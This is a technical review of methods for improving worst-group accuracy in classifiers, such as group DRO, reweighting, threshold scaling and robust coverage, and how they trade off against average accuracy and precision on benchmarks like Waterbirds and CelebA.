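On Waterbirds, early-stopped group DRO had an average accuracy of 93.2%, 4.1 points below normal ERM. ERM stopped equally early averaged 93.8%, so most of the drop came from stopping after one epoch and only 0.6 points from the change of objective. Under the strong penalty, group DRO had higher average accuracy than ERM, both in the main comparison (96.6% against 95.7%) and on the training data (99.1% against 97.6%). ERM can score lower even on the training data because it minimises a penalised loss, not the number of errors.

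On CelebA, group DRO has lower average accuracy than ERM even when both use the same regularisation. The strong penalty raised ERM's average from 94.8% to 95.8%, so group DRO is 2.3 points below the matched baseline and 1.3 below the normal one. With early stopping, the gaps are 2.8 points against the matched baseline and 3.0 against the normal one. On MultiNLI, they are 1.4 and 1.1.

Matched baselines measure only how much the objective lowers average accuracy once someone has decided to regularise heavily. They also exaggerate the gain in worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, early-stopped ERM got only 6.7% of the worst group right, so group DRO appears to gain 79 points, but nobody who cared about that group would use such an ERM model. For someone deciding whether to replace an existing ERM classifier, the right comparison is with the best ERM model they could otherwise have deployed.

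### The cost of not knowing the groups

*Just Train Twice*, which does not use group labels on the training data, lowered average accuracy by a mean of 4.2 points relative to ERM over four datasets and raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2. The losses in average accuracy ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 points. Group DRO, which uses the labels, lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points in the same comparison and raised worst-group accuracy by 20.7. Training without the labels therefore lost more average accuracy for a smaller worst-group gain, although it still closed about three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO.

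One likely reason is that much of the extra weight went to examples outside the worst group. On CelebA, the first network misclassified 94.7% of the blond men in the training data, so nearly all of them received more weight when the second network was trained. But they made up only 9.4% of the misclassified examples. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share was 19.1%. Upweighting some of the other examples still helped. When the researchers removed waterbirds on water from the upweighted set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, perhaps because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training data.

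A more general form of DRO did worse. It minimises the average loss on the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples where the loss is currently highest, which protects every subset of that size without specifying any in advance. On CelebA, its average accuracy was 82.5%, 13.1 points lower than with standard training, and its worst-group accuracy was 64.4%, 17.2 points higher. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.00852, almost exactly the share of blond men in the training data, but the highest-loss subset contained only 13% of the blond men.

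Group DRO's advantage does not hold on CivilComments, where it reached 69.9% on the worst group with an average of 88.9%, compared with 69.3% and 91.1% for *Just Train Twice*. The group DRO algorithm cannot handle overlapping groups, as the sixteen evaluation groups are, so the researchers trained it on four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of the identities. They add that balancing the two labels protects the worst group about as well on this dataset.

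### Reweighting, subsampling and a case with no gain

Two methods with similar worst-group accuracy can differ widely in average accuracy. In Seo and Han's Waterbirds experiments, group reweighting reached 86.1% on the worst group and subsampling reached 86.5%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Average accuracy was 95.1% with reweighting and 87.3% with subsampling.

Seo and Han attribute the low average to the 95% of training images that subsampling discards. The share discarded can't be the whole explanation, since subsampling discards even more of CelebA, yet its average accuracy there was 91.9%, only one percentage point lower than with reweighting. The datasets differ in how many images remain, with 5,548 in a balanced subset of CelebA and 224 in one of Waterbirds.

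A small training set doesn't always produce low average accuracy. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on small random subsets of Waterbirds and found that average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A random subset preserves the correlation between bird and background, so a network can keep a high average by using the background. In a balanced subset, the background doesn't predict the bird, so the network has to learn about the birds themselves from 224 pictures.

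On CivilComments, Seo and Han found that reweighting lowered average accuracy by 5.1 points, to 87.2%, and raised worst-group accuracy by 10.2 points, to 64.7%. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by less than half as much and raised worst-group accuracy by more.

On FMoW-WILDS, group DRO was slightly below ERM in both average and worst-region accuracy, but by less than the spread between runs (up to 2.0 points for the worst region). Reweighting was more clearly harmful, lowering the average from 52.6% to 50.1% and the worst region from 34.5% to 31.4%. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues found that, with ERM, Africa is the worst region only on images from later years than the training data. A method that responds to training losses is therefore unlikely to give Africa extra weight.

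### Two averages for the same Waterbirds model

Published average accuracies for ERM on Waterbirds fall into two clusters. Sagawa and colleagues, *Just Train Twice*, and Seo and Han report 97.2% or 97.3%. Luo and colleagues report 90.8%, Shen and Zhao 88.3%, and Park and colleagues 84.1%. Differences in training could explain a point or two of the gap. The rest probably comes from how the average is computed, because the first three papers use the adjusted average and the others appear to use the raw average over the test images.

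*Just Train Twice* reports accuracy for each group, which is enough to compute both averages for one ERM network. The network was right on 99.3% of landbirds on land, 73.3% of landbirds on water, 96.3% of waterbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Weighting these by each group's share of the training set gives 97.3%, the published average. In the raw test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the network is right on 86.3% of landbirds and 84.5% of waterbirds, for a raw average of about 86%.

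Robust training also appears to lower accuracy when measured by the adjusted average but raise it when measured by the raw average. The two-stage model in the same paper has an adjusted average of 93.3%, four points below ERM's. Its raw average must be at least 86.7%, its worst-group accuracy, and this is already higher than ERM's raw average. Group DRO has a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, so its raw average would be at least five points above ERM's, although its adjusted average is 3.8 points lower.

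The two averages differ because they weight the images differently. The adjusted average uses the proportions of the training mix, where 95% of images follow the correlation between bird and background. For each point of accuracy that robust training loses on those images, it must gain 19 points on the images that break the correlation to keep the adjusted average unchanged. In the raw test average, a gain of one point is enough.

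Shen and Zhao show that, to maximise expected performance on test data, one should weight each training example by its probability in the test data divided by its probability in the training data. If the two datasets have the same mix, every ratio is one, and the right weighting is the equal weighting that ERM uses. They attribute the lower averages of robust methods to weights that don't match the test mix. Their own method assumes that, for each label, every value of the spurious attribute is equally common in the test data. This is true of the raw Waterbirds test set, where their method has the highest average (94.0%).

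Both averages are valid. The adjusted average estimates how much accuracy a user would lose if future data looked like the training data, and the raw average estimates how much the user would gain or lose if birds and backgrounds were uncorrelated. But a table that mixes the two can mislead readers. Luo and colleagues list two-stage upweighting at 93.3% on Waterbirds, the same adjusted average that *Just Train Twice* reported, next to an ERM average of 90.8%. A reader would conclude that the method raises average accuracy by 2.5 points, but *Just Train Twice* reports a loss of 4.0 points.

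CelebA is safer for comparisons between papers because nobody rebalanced its test set. In the papers above, ERM's average accuracy on CelebA ranges only from 94.8% to 95.6%, and group DRO lowers it by 1.3 to 3.0 points.

### Baselines, tuning and chance

Papers that use the adjusted average report similar average accuracies for ERM on Waterbirds but different worst-group accuracies, including 60.0%, 63.7%, 72.6% and 76.3%, all with ResNet-50. A lower baseline makes robust training appear to gain more worst-group accuracy for a similar loss in average accuracy. The group DRO results in *Just Train Twice* are identical to those of Sagawa and colleagues on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, so they were probably copied, but the ERM results differ. As a result, on Waterbirds, group DRO loses 3.5 points of average accuracy and gains 27.7 points of worst-group accuracy in one paper, but loses 3.8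 and gains 18.8 in the other.

Tuning accounts for some of the variation. In a separate comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and stopping time for ERM, reweighting and group DRO, stopping each method at its best worst-group validation accuracy. On Waterbirds, reweighting reached 95.1% average accuracy and 88.0% worst-group accuracy, while group DRO reached 93.5% and 91.4%. Reweighting was therefore 1.6 points better on average but 3.4 points worse on the worst group. On CelebA, both averaged 92.9%, but group DRO was 5.6 points better on the worst group. On MultiNLI, reweighting had no advantage, with 81.2% average accuracy and 64.8% on the worst group.

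The rule for selecting models can matter more than the training method. *Just Train Twice* reports that tuning its method for average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Shen and Zhao select every model by average accuracy, and in their Waterbirds results the same method performs almost identically to ERM, with 88.3% average accuracy and 68.8% worst-group accuracy. Selecting by average accuracy removed both the method's loss in average accuracy and its gain in worst-group accuracy. A method that needs no group labels for training may still need them for model selection.

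The benchmarks make that choice unusually easy. The Waterbirds validation set, for example, is balanced, so it contains far more examples of the rare groups than a random sample of the training data would. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested correction methods with skewed validation sets and concluded that too few minority examples make model selection unreliable. Using a smaller validation set also lowered worst-group accuracy. *Just Train Twice* reached 86.7% on the worst group with the full Waterbirds validation set, but 76.0% with a twentieth of it, about 60 images.

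Chance differences between training runs are large enough to obscure some of the losses in average accuracy. In Seo and Han's results, group DRO lost 1.4 points on Waterbirds, but its average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across three runs, which is too much variation to establish that the average fell. The losses of 2.3 points on CelebA and CivilComments are more certain, since no standard deviation there exceeds 0.8. Worst-group accuracy under ERM varies far more, with standard deviations of 6.1 points on CelebA and 6.8 on CivilComments, so the gain in worst-group accuracy is less certain than the loss in average accuracy.

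The error margins that Sagawa and colleagues report reflect the sampling error from a finite test set and don't include the variation from retraining the network. For tuned ERM on Waterbirds, they report a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% ± 1.9, with the margin based on about 640 test images.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Shen and Zhao's table is the cleanest of the recent comparisons because they retrained every model in it three times. On CivilComments, resampling with known attributes lowered average accuracy from 87.6% to 84.6% and raised worst-group accuracy from 48.2% to 62.2%. Group DRO lowered the average and raised the worst group by smaller amounts. Their own method matches the assumed test mix. With known attributes, it had the highest average accuracy, 87.9%, but its worst-group accuracy was 43.3%, below ERM's.

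They also used a dataset of coloured digits in which colour predicts the digit in all but 0.5% or 2% of the training images. At 0.5%, resampling raised average accuracy from 81.7% with ERM to 95.0%, and worst-group accuracy from 1.1% to 66.4%. A network that used only colour would be right on 99.5% of the training images, so ERM's average of 81.7% means that the test images break the correlation much more often. The higher average therefore isn't evidence that robust training preserves average accuracy on data like the training data. At 2%, group DRO left average accuracy unchanged at 95.2% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 56.8% to 40.9%.

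The table in Luo and colleagues is harder to use because it combines new and old results. According to its caption, all figures are means over three runs. But the Waterbirds and CelebA rows for two-stage upweighting and for Learning from Failure, a related method that trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one, were almost certainly copied from *Just Train Twice*. They match its 2021 figures to the decimal and have no standard deviations.

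One CelebA row appears to combine results from two different models. It lists two-stage upweighting without validation group labels at 88.0% average accuracy and 40.6% worst-group accuracy. In the 2021 paper, the 88.0% comes from the model tuned for worst-group accuracy and the 40.6% from the model tuned for average accuracy. The row for Learning from Failure has the same problem. Both rows probably understate the average accuracy of methods without group labels.

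In 2026, the remaining CelebA results still show a drop in average accuracy. SAGE, which uses no group labels, lowered it by 5.4 points. Last-layer retraining, which uses group labels from the validation set, lowered it by 4.2 points and reached 88.3% accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO lowered it by 1.6 points and reached 88.9% on the worst group.

The datasets and networks have changed less than the methods. In 2025, Dharmasiri and colleagues still used ResNet-50 for most of their image datasets and BERT for text, and they still reported the adjusted average. These networks are small by 2026 standards. A larger pretrained model with better core features might lose less average accuracy under robust training, or might have less to gain from it.

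## How much of the worst-group gain comes from shifting decision thresholds

An engineer can raise a classifier's worst-group accuracy without retraining it. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score, so raising one class's scores changes which errors it makes. Varying the size of this adjustment traces a curve of average and worst-group accuracy for a single network. Retraining with a robust method is worthwhile only if it produces a network with a better curve, but the method may merely reach a different point on the ERM network's curve.

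### Class-specific scaling

Seo and Han separate the two effects with class-specific scaling, which multiplies each class's score by a chosen factor before the classifier picks the highest. If a network scores a face 0.3 for "blond" and 0.7 for "dark", multiplying the blond score by anything above 2.33 (0.7/0.3) changes the prediction to "blond". When the two scores add up to one, multiplying the blond score by $s$ is the same as predicting "blond" whenever the original blond score exceeds $1/(1+s)$. A factor of 2.33 lowers that threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, and a factor of 4 lowers it to 0.2.

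Scaling doesn't change the order of the images. If a blond man scores 0.1 for "blond" and a dark-haired woman scores 0.2, any threshold low enough to label the man blond also labels the woman blond. A better trade-off curve requires a network that scores the man higher than the woman.

Seo and Han choose the factors on validation data with group labels:

1. Run the trained network on the validation images and store its scores.
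2. Try a range of factors for one class and keep the one that gives the best result on the target measure, such as worst-group accuracy.
3. Hold that factor fixed and do the same for the next class.
4. Multiply the scores of new images by the chosen factors.

The search is greedy, meaning it sets one factor at a time. This can miss the best combination, but trying every combination would be infeasible for the 62 classes of FMoW-WILDS. With two classes, only the ratio of the factors matters, so a single pass is enough.

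*KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, uses a similar search to set a separate threshold for each patient group. The search makes four passes over a grid of 97 values, adjusting one threshold at a time, and may stop at a local optimum. Overall accuracy must stay at least 96% of its original value, so a model that starts at 90% can't drop below 86.4%.

Menon and colleagues had already adjusted thresholds to help rare groups and claimed a benefit "in certain settings". Seo and Han's contribution was to use the adjustment as a test of robust training.

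### Scaled ERM against group DRO

Scaling raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 34.5% to 82.8%, most of the way to group DRO's 88.4%. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 76.3% to 81.6%, compared with 88.0% for group DRO.

These figures come from a table in which Seo and Han chose the factors separately for each measure. The best average and the best worst-group accuracy in a row therefore come from different classifier settings and cannot be achieved together. Their appendix gives both accuracies at the setting chosen for the worst group, where scaled ERM reaches 82.1% on the worst group of CelebA, slightly less than in the main table.

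| Dataset | ERM | ERM scaled for the worst group | Group DRO, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 95.5 / 34.5 | 92.2 / 82.1 | 93.2 / 88.4 |
| Waterbirds | 97.2 / 76.3 | 97.2 / 81.6 | 95.8 / 88.0 |

Each pair gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

On CelebA, shifting ERM's decision thresholds reproduces 88% of group DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy. But it lowers average accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 for group DRO. Group DRO is therefore better on both measures and must have a better trade-off curve in that region. On Waterbirds, shifting thresholds reproduces 45% of the gain and leaves average accuracy unchanged. None of the settings that Seo and Han's search found for ERM recovers the other 6.4 points.

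Methods that need no group labels in training look weaker by this test. On CelebA, scaled ERM beats the two-stage upweighting of *Just Train Twice* by 4.2 points on average and 1.0 point on the worst group. These results come from different papers, but the two ERM baselines have nearly the same average accuracy, and both methods use validation group labels. On Waterbirds, two-stage upweighting is 5.1 points better than scaled ERM on the worst group but 3.9 points worse on average.

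An earlier version of the same work, *Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, claimed that the gains of existing methods "mainly come from trade-offs at the expense of average accuracy". The later abstract says only that the gains often come with a loss of average accuracy. The later wording fits the results better, because the earlier claim is roughly right for CelebA but wrong for Waterbirds.

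Although shifting thresholds could produce most of group DRO's gain, group DRO may not work that way. The precision results below help test this by showing how its errors change.

### Why thresholds help more on CelebA

The two datasets differ in which groups are rare. In CelebA, the two smallest groups are both blond. *ExMap* counts 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women in the training set, against 66,874 dark-haired men and 71,629 dark-haired women. Raising the blond score improves accuracy in both blond groups and adds errors only in the two large groups, which can lose some accuracy without becoming the worst group.

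The rare groups in Waterbirds are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, one from each class. Multiplying the waterbird score by a larger factor can raise accuracy on the first group but never on the second, and a larger landbird factor has the opposite effect. The ERM network in *Just Train Twice* correctly classified 72.6% of waterbirds on land and 73.3% of landbirds on water, so no choice of factors could raise its worst-group accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Seo and Han's network gained 5.3 points, presumably because its accuracies on the two rare groups were further apart to begin with.

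*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides an independent check by comparing 20 training methods on 12 datasets. In one setting, the methods had no information about the spurious attribute, so any balancing had to use the classes alone. Resampling the classes to equal size raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% to 74.1%. On Waterbirds, the change from 69.1% to 70.0% was well within the variation between runs. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* likewise describes class balancing as surprisingly powerful for a technique that needs no group labels, and one would expect it to work well on a dataset like CelebA.

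Class imbalance doesn't explain the difference, because both datasets are heavily imbalanced. The larger class exceeds the smaller by 70 percentage points in CelebA and by 54 in Waterbirds. The datasets differ more in how closely the attribute follows the label. Yang and colleagues measured this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1, and reported 0.87 for Waterbirds and 0.31 for CelebA. Pictures with water in them usually show a waterbird, but even the pictures of women in CelebA usually show dark hair. A classifier that looked only at gender would therefore call everyone dark-haired, and correcting it means making "blond" easier to predict.

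### Different factors for different images

Even on CelebA, a single factor for the blond class is a compromise between women and men. Dark-haired women outnumber blond women by about 3 to 1 in the training data, while dark-haired men outnumber blond men by 48 to 1. A factor large enough to offset the ratio among men would be far too large for women.

Seo and Han's cluster-wise scaling uses different factors for different images. It groups the validation images by their network features, searches for a set of factors for each cluster, and gives each new image the factors of the nearest cluster. If the clusters separate men from women, the blond factor can be higher for men. In Waterbirds, the classifier could favour landbirds on water backgrounds and waterbirds on land backgrounds, which no single factor can do. Seo and Han report that this version can improve both average and robust accuracy.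 It needs no attribute label for a new image, because the features determine the cluster.

One can also set thresholds directly for each group. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) recommends trying this on the original data before generating synthetic examples, and reports that synthetic data then adds little. But a classifier with a threshold for each demographic group must know which group a new person belongs to. Using clusters instead avoids this requirement, but the clusters may not match the groups that matter.

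A method can also build the adjustment into training. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) adds a margin in favour of minority groups to the loss, with a strength $\tau$ that is zero in standard training. As $\tau$ rose from 0 to 2, average accuracy fell steadily on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift (a dataset of cats and dogs with indoor or outdoor backgrounds). Worst-group accuracy generally peaked around $\tau = 1$, the value at which the method's theory predicts the lowest error when all groups count equally. Beyond the peak, both accuracies fell.

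### Comparing whole curves

A single pair of accuracies depends on where someone happened to set the thresholds. Seo and Han therefore propose robust coverage, the area under a model's Pareto frontier as its scaling factors vary:

$$\text{coverage} = \int_0^1 \max_{s}\,\{\,\text{worst-group accuracy}(s) : \text{average accuracy}(s) \ge c\,\}\; dc$$

Here $s$ is a set of scaling factors and $c$ is a minimum average accuracy. For each $c$, the metric uses the highest worst-group accuracy among the settings of $s$ with average accuracy of at least $c$, or zero if there are none. It then averages these values over all $c$ from 0 to 100%. The same calculation can use unbiased accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy.

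Known operating points put a minimum on this number, since trying further thresholds can only add to the area. Group DRO's unscaled result on CelebA, 93.2% on average and 88.4% on the worst group, guarantees a coverage of at least 0.932 × 88.4, or 82.4. The two ERM points in the table above guarantee 76.8. The same calculation for Waterbirds, with Seo and Han's unscaled results for the robust methods, gives:

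| Method on Waterbirds | Average / worst group | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, scaled for the worst group | 97.2 / 81.6 | 79.3 |
| Group DRO | 95.8 / 88.0 | 84.3 |
| Group reweighting | 95.1 / 86.1 | 81.9 |
| Subsampling | 87.3 / 86.5 | 75.5 |

Group DRO and reweighting both reach higher worst-group accuracy than scaled ERM does and lose only a moderate amount of average accuracy, so they improve the trade-off curve. Subsampling also reaches higher worst-group accuracy than scaled ERM, but it loses so much average accuracy that its minimum coverage is lower than scaled ERM's. Searching over subsampling's thresholds might recover some of that loss, so the bottom of the ranking is less certain than the top.

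Coverage is a weak guide to choosing a model when the user needs high average accuracy. For ERM on CelebA, nearly 99% of the coverage of 76.8 comes from floors below 92.2%, where the best available worst-group accuracy is always 82.1%. A user who needs an average accuracy of at least 94% cares only about the small part of the curve above that floor, and two models could differ greatly there with almost identical coverage. The curve itself is more informative for this user than the area under it.

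### The conflict with precision

Lowering the threshold for a class makes the classifier find more members of the class, but also wrongly include more outsiders. Precision measures that second effect as the share of images the classifier labels "blond" that are blond. When the label is part of a group's definition, group accuracy measures only the share of members the classifier finds.

Yang and colleagues reported each model's worst-case precision, the lowest precision for any class, and found that it tends to fall as worst-group accuracy rises. They call this a fundamental trade-off. The table gives their results for ERM and group DRO with group labels available. The last column is AUROC, which for two classes is the chance that a random member of one class scores higher for that class than a random non-member. Scaling the class scores doesn't reorder the images in that case, so AUROC stays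 the same.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-case precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 95.1 → 91.4 | 62.6 → 89.0 | 76.4 → 61.5 | 98.4 → 98.1 |
| CivilComments | 85.4 → 81.8 | 63.7 → 70.6 | 57.8 → 49.6 | 90.0 → 88.8 |
| MultiNLI | 80.9 → 81.1 | 66.8 → 76.0 | 76.0 → 74.7 | 93.6 → 93.7 |
| MetaShift | 91.3 → 91.0 | 82.6 → 85.6 | 90.6 → 90.0 | 97.3 → 97.5 |
| Waterbirds | 84.1 → 88.8 | 69.1 → 78.6 | 60.7 → 70.9 | 91.0 → 95.5 |

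The published CelebA figures let us estimate how many images are involved. The test set has 2,660 images of blond people and 17,302 of dark-haired people. ERM correctly labels about 2,420 of the blond people and mislabels about 740 of the dark-haired people as blond. Group DRO correctly labels about 130 more blond people, at least 47 of them men, but mislabels about 870 more dark-haired people. AUROC barely changes. We would expect this pattern if group DRO mainly lowered the threshold for predicting "blond", and it supports the threshold explanation more directly than Seo and Han's comparison does.

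The overall AUROC isn't conclusive, because only 180 of the 2,660 blond test images show men. Even if the network ranked those men much better, raising their own AUROC by seven points, the overall AUROC would rise by less than half a point. Group DRO's advantage over scaled ERM suggests that the ranking of blond men did improve somewhat.

The pattern is the opposite on Waterbirds, where all four measures rise. The network trained with group DRO therefore finds more waterbirds with fewer false alarms, and changing the threshold could not have raised its AUROC. Across the 19 methods in Yang and colleagues' tables, the correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision is about −0.6 on CelebA and +0.8 on Waterbirds, so "fundamental" is too strong a word for the conflict between them. The conflict is severe when a method helps the worst group by predicting a rare class more often,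 but it can disappear when the method makes the network better at telling the classes apart.

Where the conflict does occur, the usual measures hide it. Balanced accuracy, the mean over classes of the share of members found, was 93.4% for ERM on CelebA and 93.3% for group DRO, although precision had dropped by 15 points. Yang and colleagues worry most about medical diagnosis, where a low-precision model would send many people for treatment or tests they don't need. The habit has persisted all the same. In late 2025, Park and colleagues still used worst-group accuracy as their primary measure, with average accuracy beside it. (Their Waterbirds figures for ERM and group DRO match the table above to the decimal, so they probably took them from it.)

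The ranking can also improve without better features. Last-layer retraining keeps the features of an ERM network, yet on Waterbirds it raised AUROC from 91.0% to 97.4% and worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 91.0%. Refitting the layer changes how much each feature counts, whereas scaling can only shift the balance between classes. On datasets dominated by spurious correlations, Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing the data for the classifier layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while rebalancing it for the features lowered it by 0.3. *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) suggests that group DRO may also adjust the last layer and leave biased features in place, because networks trained with it on CelebA had high group accuracy but still scored high on measures of bias.

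Threshold shifts can also make a method look worse for the worst group than it is. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tested a procedure that adjusts thresholds to even out error rates between demographic groups. The procedure lowered worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points, but lowered balanced accuracy in the worst group by only 3.2. These groups contain both labels, so moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for another within the group. That exchange accounts for about three quarters of the apparent harm, and the remaining 3.2 points are a loss by either measure.

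### Group labels and validation data

Class-specific scaling takes little compute, but finding the setting with the best worst-group accuracy requires a validation set with group labels. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) objects that such labels may be expensive, noisy or missing, and that nobody may know in advance which groups matter. This counts against scaled ERM as a replacement for methods that use no group labels, but it matters less in a comparison with group DRO, which needs group labels for the training set as well.

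Class labels can partly replace group labels. Yang and colleagues chose when to stop training by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels. Compared with the best stopping point identified using test-set group labels, this lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.0 points on CelebA, 0.8 on Waterbirds and 2.4 on average over the 12 datasets. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered it by 18.6, 7.2 and 10.2 points, respectively. An engineer could also choose scaling factors by worst-class accuracy, but on CelebA this would miss the difference between blond men and blond women, who are in the same class.

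The validation set also has to be large enough. CelebA's validation set has 19,867 images, but only 182 show blond men, so the sampling error on that group's accuracy is about three points when the accuracy is near 80%. Seo and Han found that cluster-wise scaling fails when little validation data is available. A 1% sample of the CelebA set has about two blond men. With two, the measured accuracy on this group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and if the images fall into more than two clusters, at least one cluster has no blond men from which to set its scaling factor.

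## Whether the two accuracies rise and fall together across models

Engineers often choose among classifiers that differ in architecture, pretraining and settings, and average accuracy may be the only figure they have for all of them. They can safely use it to judge worst-group accuracy only if models with higher averages also do better on the worst group. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern across many models and datasets, where accuracy on data like the training data (in-distribution accuracy) strongly predicted accuracy on data from a shifted distribution. Later work has found that the relation can become nonlinear or reverse when the data contain a spurious attribute, and that it depends on which models are compared.

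### A curve through 500 models

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 ERM models on each of six image datasets, using every combination of five pretrained networks, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths from 1 to 25 epochs. Each dataset has a majority and a minority subpopulation. The subpopulation predicts the label in the first three datasets below but not in the last three, where the minority is only rare.

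| Dataset | Task | Majority / minority | Training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoor / outdoor | 88% of cats indoors, 88% of dogs outdoors |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water / land background | 80% of each kind of bird on its usual background |
| Modified-CIFAR4, version 1 | Moves by air or by land | Vehicles / animals | 90% of "air" images show planes, 90% of "land" images show horses |
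| PACS | 7 kinds of object | Photos / cartoons | 67% photos, 33% cartoons |
| OfficeHome | 65 kinds of object | Product photos / clip art | 83% product photos, 17% clip art |
| Modified-CIFAR4, version 2 | Moves by air or by land | Vehicles / animals | 90% vehicles, 10% animals |

These subpopulations are broader than groups defined by both a label and an attribute. The outdoor pictures in MetaShift include cats and dogs, so accuracy on them is a mean over two groups, and worst-group accuracy can't be higher than that mean.

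Liang and colleagues plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy for 500 models, and the points fell close to a single curve, which they call a moon shape. On the datasets where the minority is merely rare, the curve bends only slightly and the two accuracies rise together. On the datasets with a spurious correlation, the curve bends strongly, and over part of its range minority accuracy falls steadily as majority accuracy rises.

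An average can hide a fall in minority accuracy. Liang and colleagues describe their setting as a training mix of 90% majority and 10% minority with a balanced test set, although most of their datasets depart from that mix. Suppose one model gets 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority right, and a second gets 93% and 48%.

| | Majority | Minority | In-distribution (90/10) | Balanced (50/50) |
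|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 60% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Second model | 93% | 48% | 88.5% | 70.5% |

Someone choosing by in-distribution accuracy would take the second model, which makes 12 more errors per hundred minority images.

If the majority's share of the data is $r$, in-distribution accuracy rises as long as the minority loses fewer than $r/(1-r)$ points for each point the majority gains. This threshold is nine points at a 90/10 mix, about five for OfficeHome and two for PACS. Balanced accuracy falls when the minority loses more than one point for each point the majority gains. At a 90/10 mix, in-distribution and balanced accuracy therefore rank the models in opposite orders whenever the minority loses between one and nine points per majority point gained.

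Models do not have to fall on a curve. One can choose at random which of two trained models classifies each image and, by varying the odds, reach any point on the straight line between them. The trained models fell well away from such lines. Wherever the curve dips below one, choosing at random between two other models would match a trained model's accuracy on the majority and beat it on the minority.

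### Why the curve bends

The curve could in principle come from the choice of scale. Miller and colleagues had found straight lines after a probit transform, and a straight line on the probit scale is a curve in ordinary percentages. The transform replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal distribution that has that share of the probability below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If minority accuracy is always one unit lower than majority accuracy on this scale, it rises from 50% to 84.1% when majority accuracy rises from 84.1% to 97.7%. When majority accuracy rises another 2.2 points, to 99.9%, minority accuracy rises 13.6 points.

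Liang and colleagues replotted their results on the probit scale. The curves became straight on the three datasets with rare minorities, consistent with the earlier linear trend, but stayed bent on the three with spurious correlations. The probit transform preserves the order of accuracies, so it could not have turned the falling stretch into part of a rising line.

To test whether the spurious correlation causes the bend, they varied its strength in the first version of Modified-CIFAR4. Every training set had 10,000 images, with 5,000 in each class, and always included 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. Only the overlap between class and subpopulation changed, and the test data stayed the same. The stronger the correlation, the more the curve bent. A curve also appeared in a version of PACS with equal numbers of photos, cartoons and sketches, so the bend does not require subpopulations of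 unequal size.

The shape also persisted on MetaShift under three robust methods: group DRO; invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every environment; and VREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments. So robust training doesn't by itself restore a straight line. But the robust models could still lie on a different curve from the ERM ones, and a higher curve would be a real improvement.

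Liang and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on thresholds. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of class members a model finds against the share of non-members it wrongly includes, as the threshold moves. If different models behave like different thresholds on one such curve, they exchange errors in one class for errors in the other, and the two subpopulations feel this differently because they contain the classes in different proportions. Write TPR and TNR for the shares of the two classes that a model classifies correctly, $Y$ for the label, $Z$ for the subpopulation, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ for the shares of each class that belong to the majority. Their theorem gives the accuracy gap between the subpopulations as

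$$\text{gap} = \frac{P(Y{=}1)\,P(Y{=}0)}{P(Z{=}1)\,P(Z{=}0)}\;|\pi_1-\pi_0|\;|\text{TPR}-\text{TNR}|$$

Suppose the classes are equally common and the majority contains 90% of class 1 and 30% of class 0. Class 1 then makes up 75% of the majority but only 12.5% of the minority. Lowering the threshold for class 1 might raise TPR from 85% to 95% and lower TNR from 88% to 75%. Majority accuracy would rise from 85.8% to 90.0%, and minority accuracy would fall from 87.6% to 77.5%.

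The theorem assumes that images with the same label look alike in both subpopulations, so it accounts for the effect of different class proportions but not for models that use a visible spurious attribute, such as the background, to predict the label. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that networks with different architectures may not share one ROC curve.

### Inverse relations within a training run

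Comparing models of different architectures can miss a conflict between the two accuracies that is clear among models of the same architecture. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, using the Camelyon17 collection of tissue images. The task is to detect tumours, and the shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. They took ten networks with the same architecture, pretrained from different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten further seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 ERM models.

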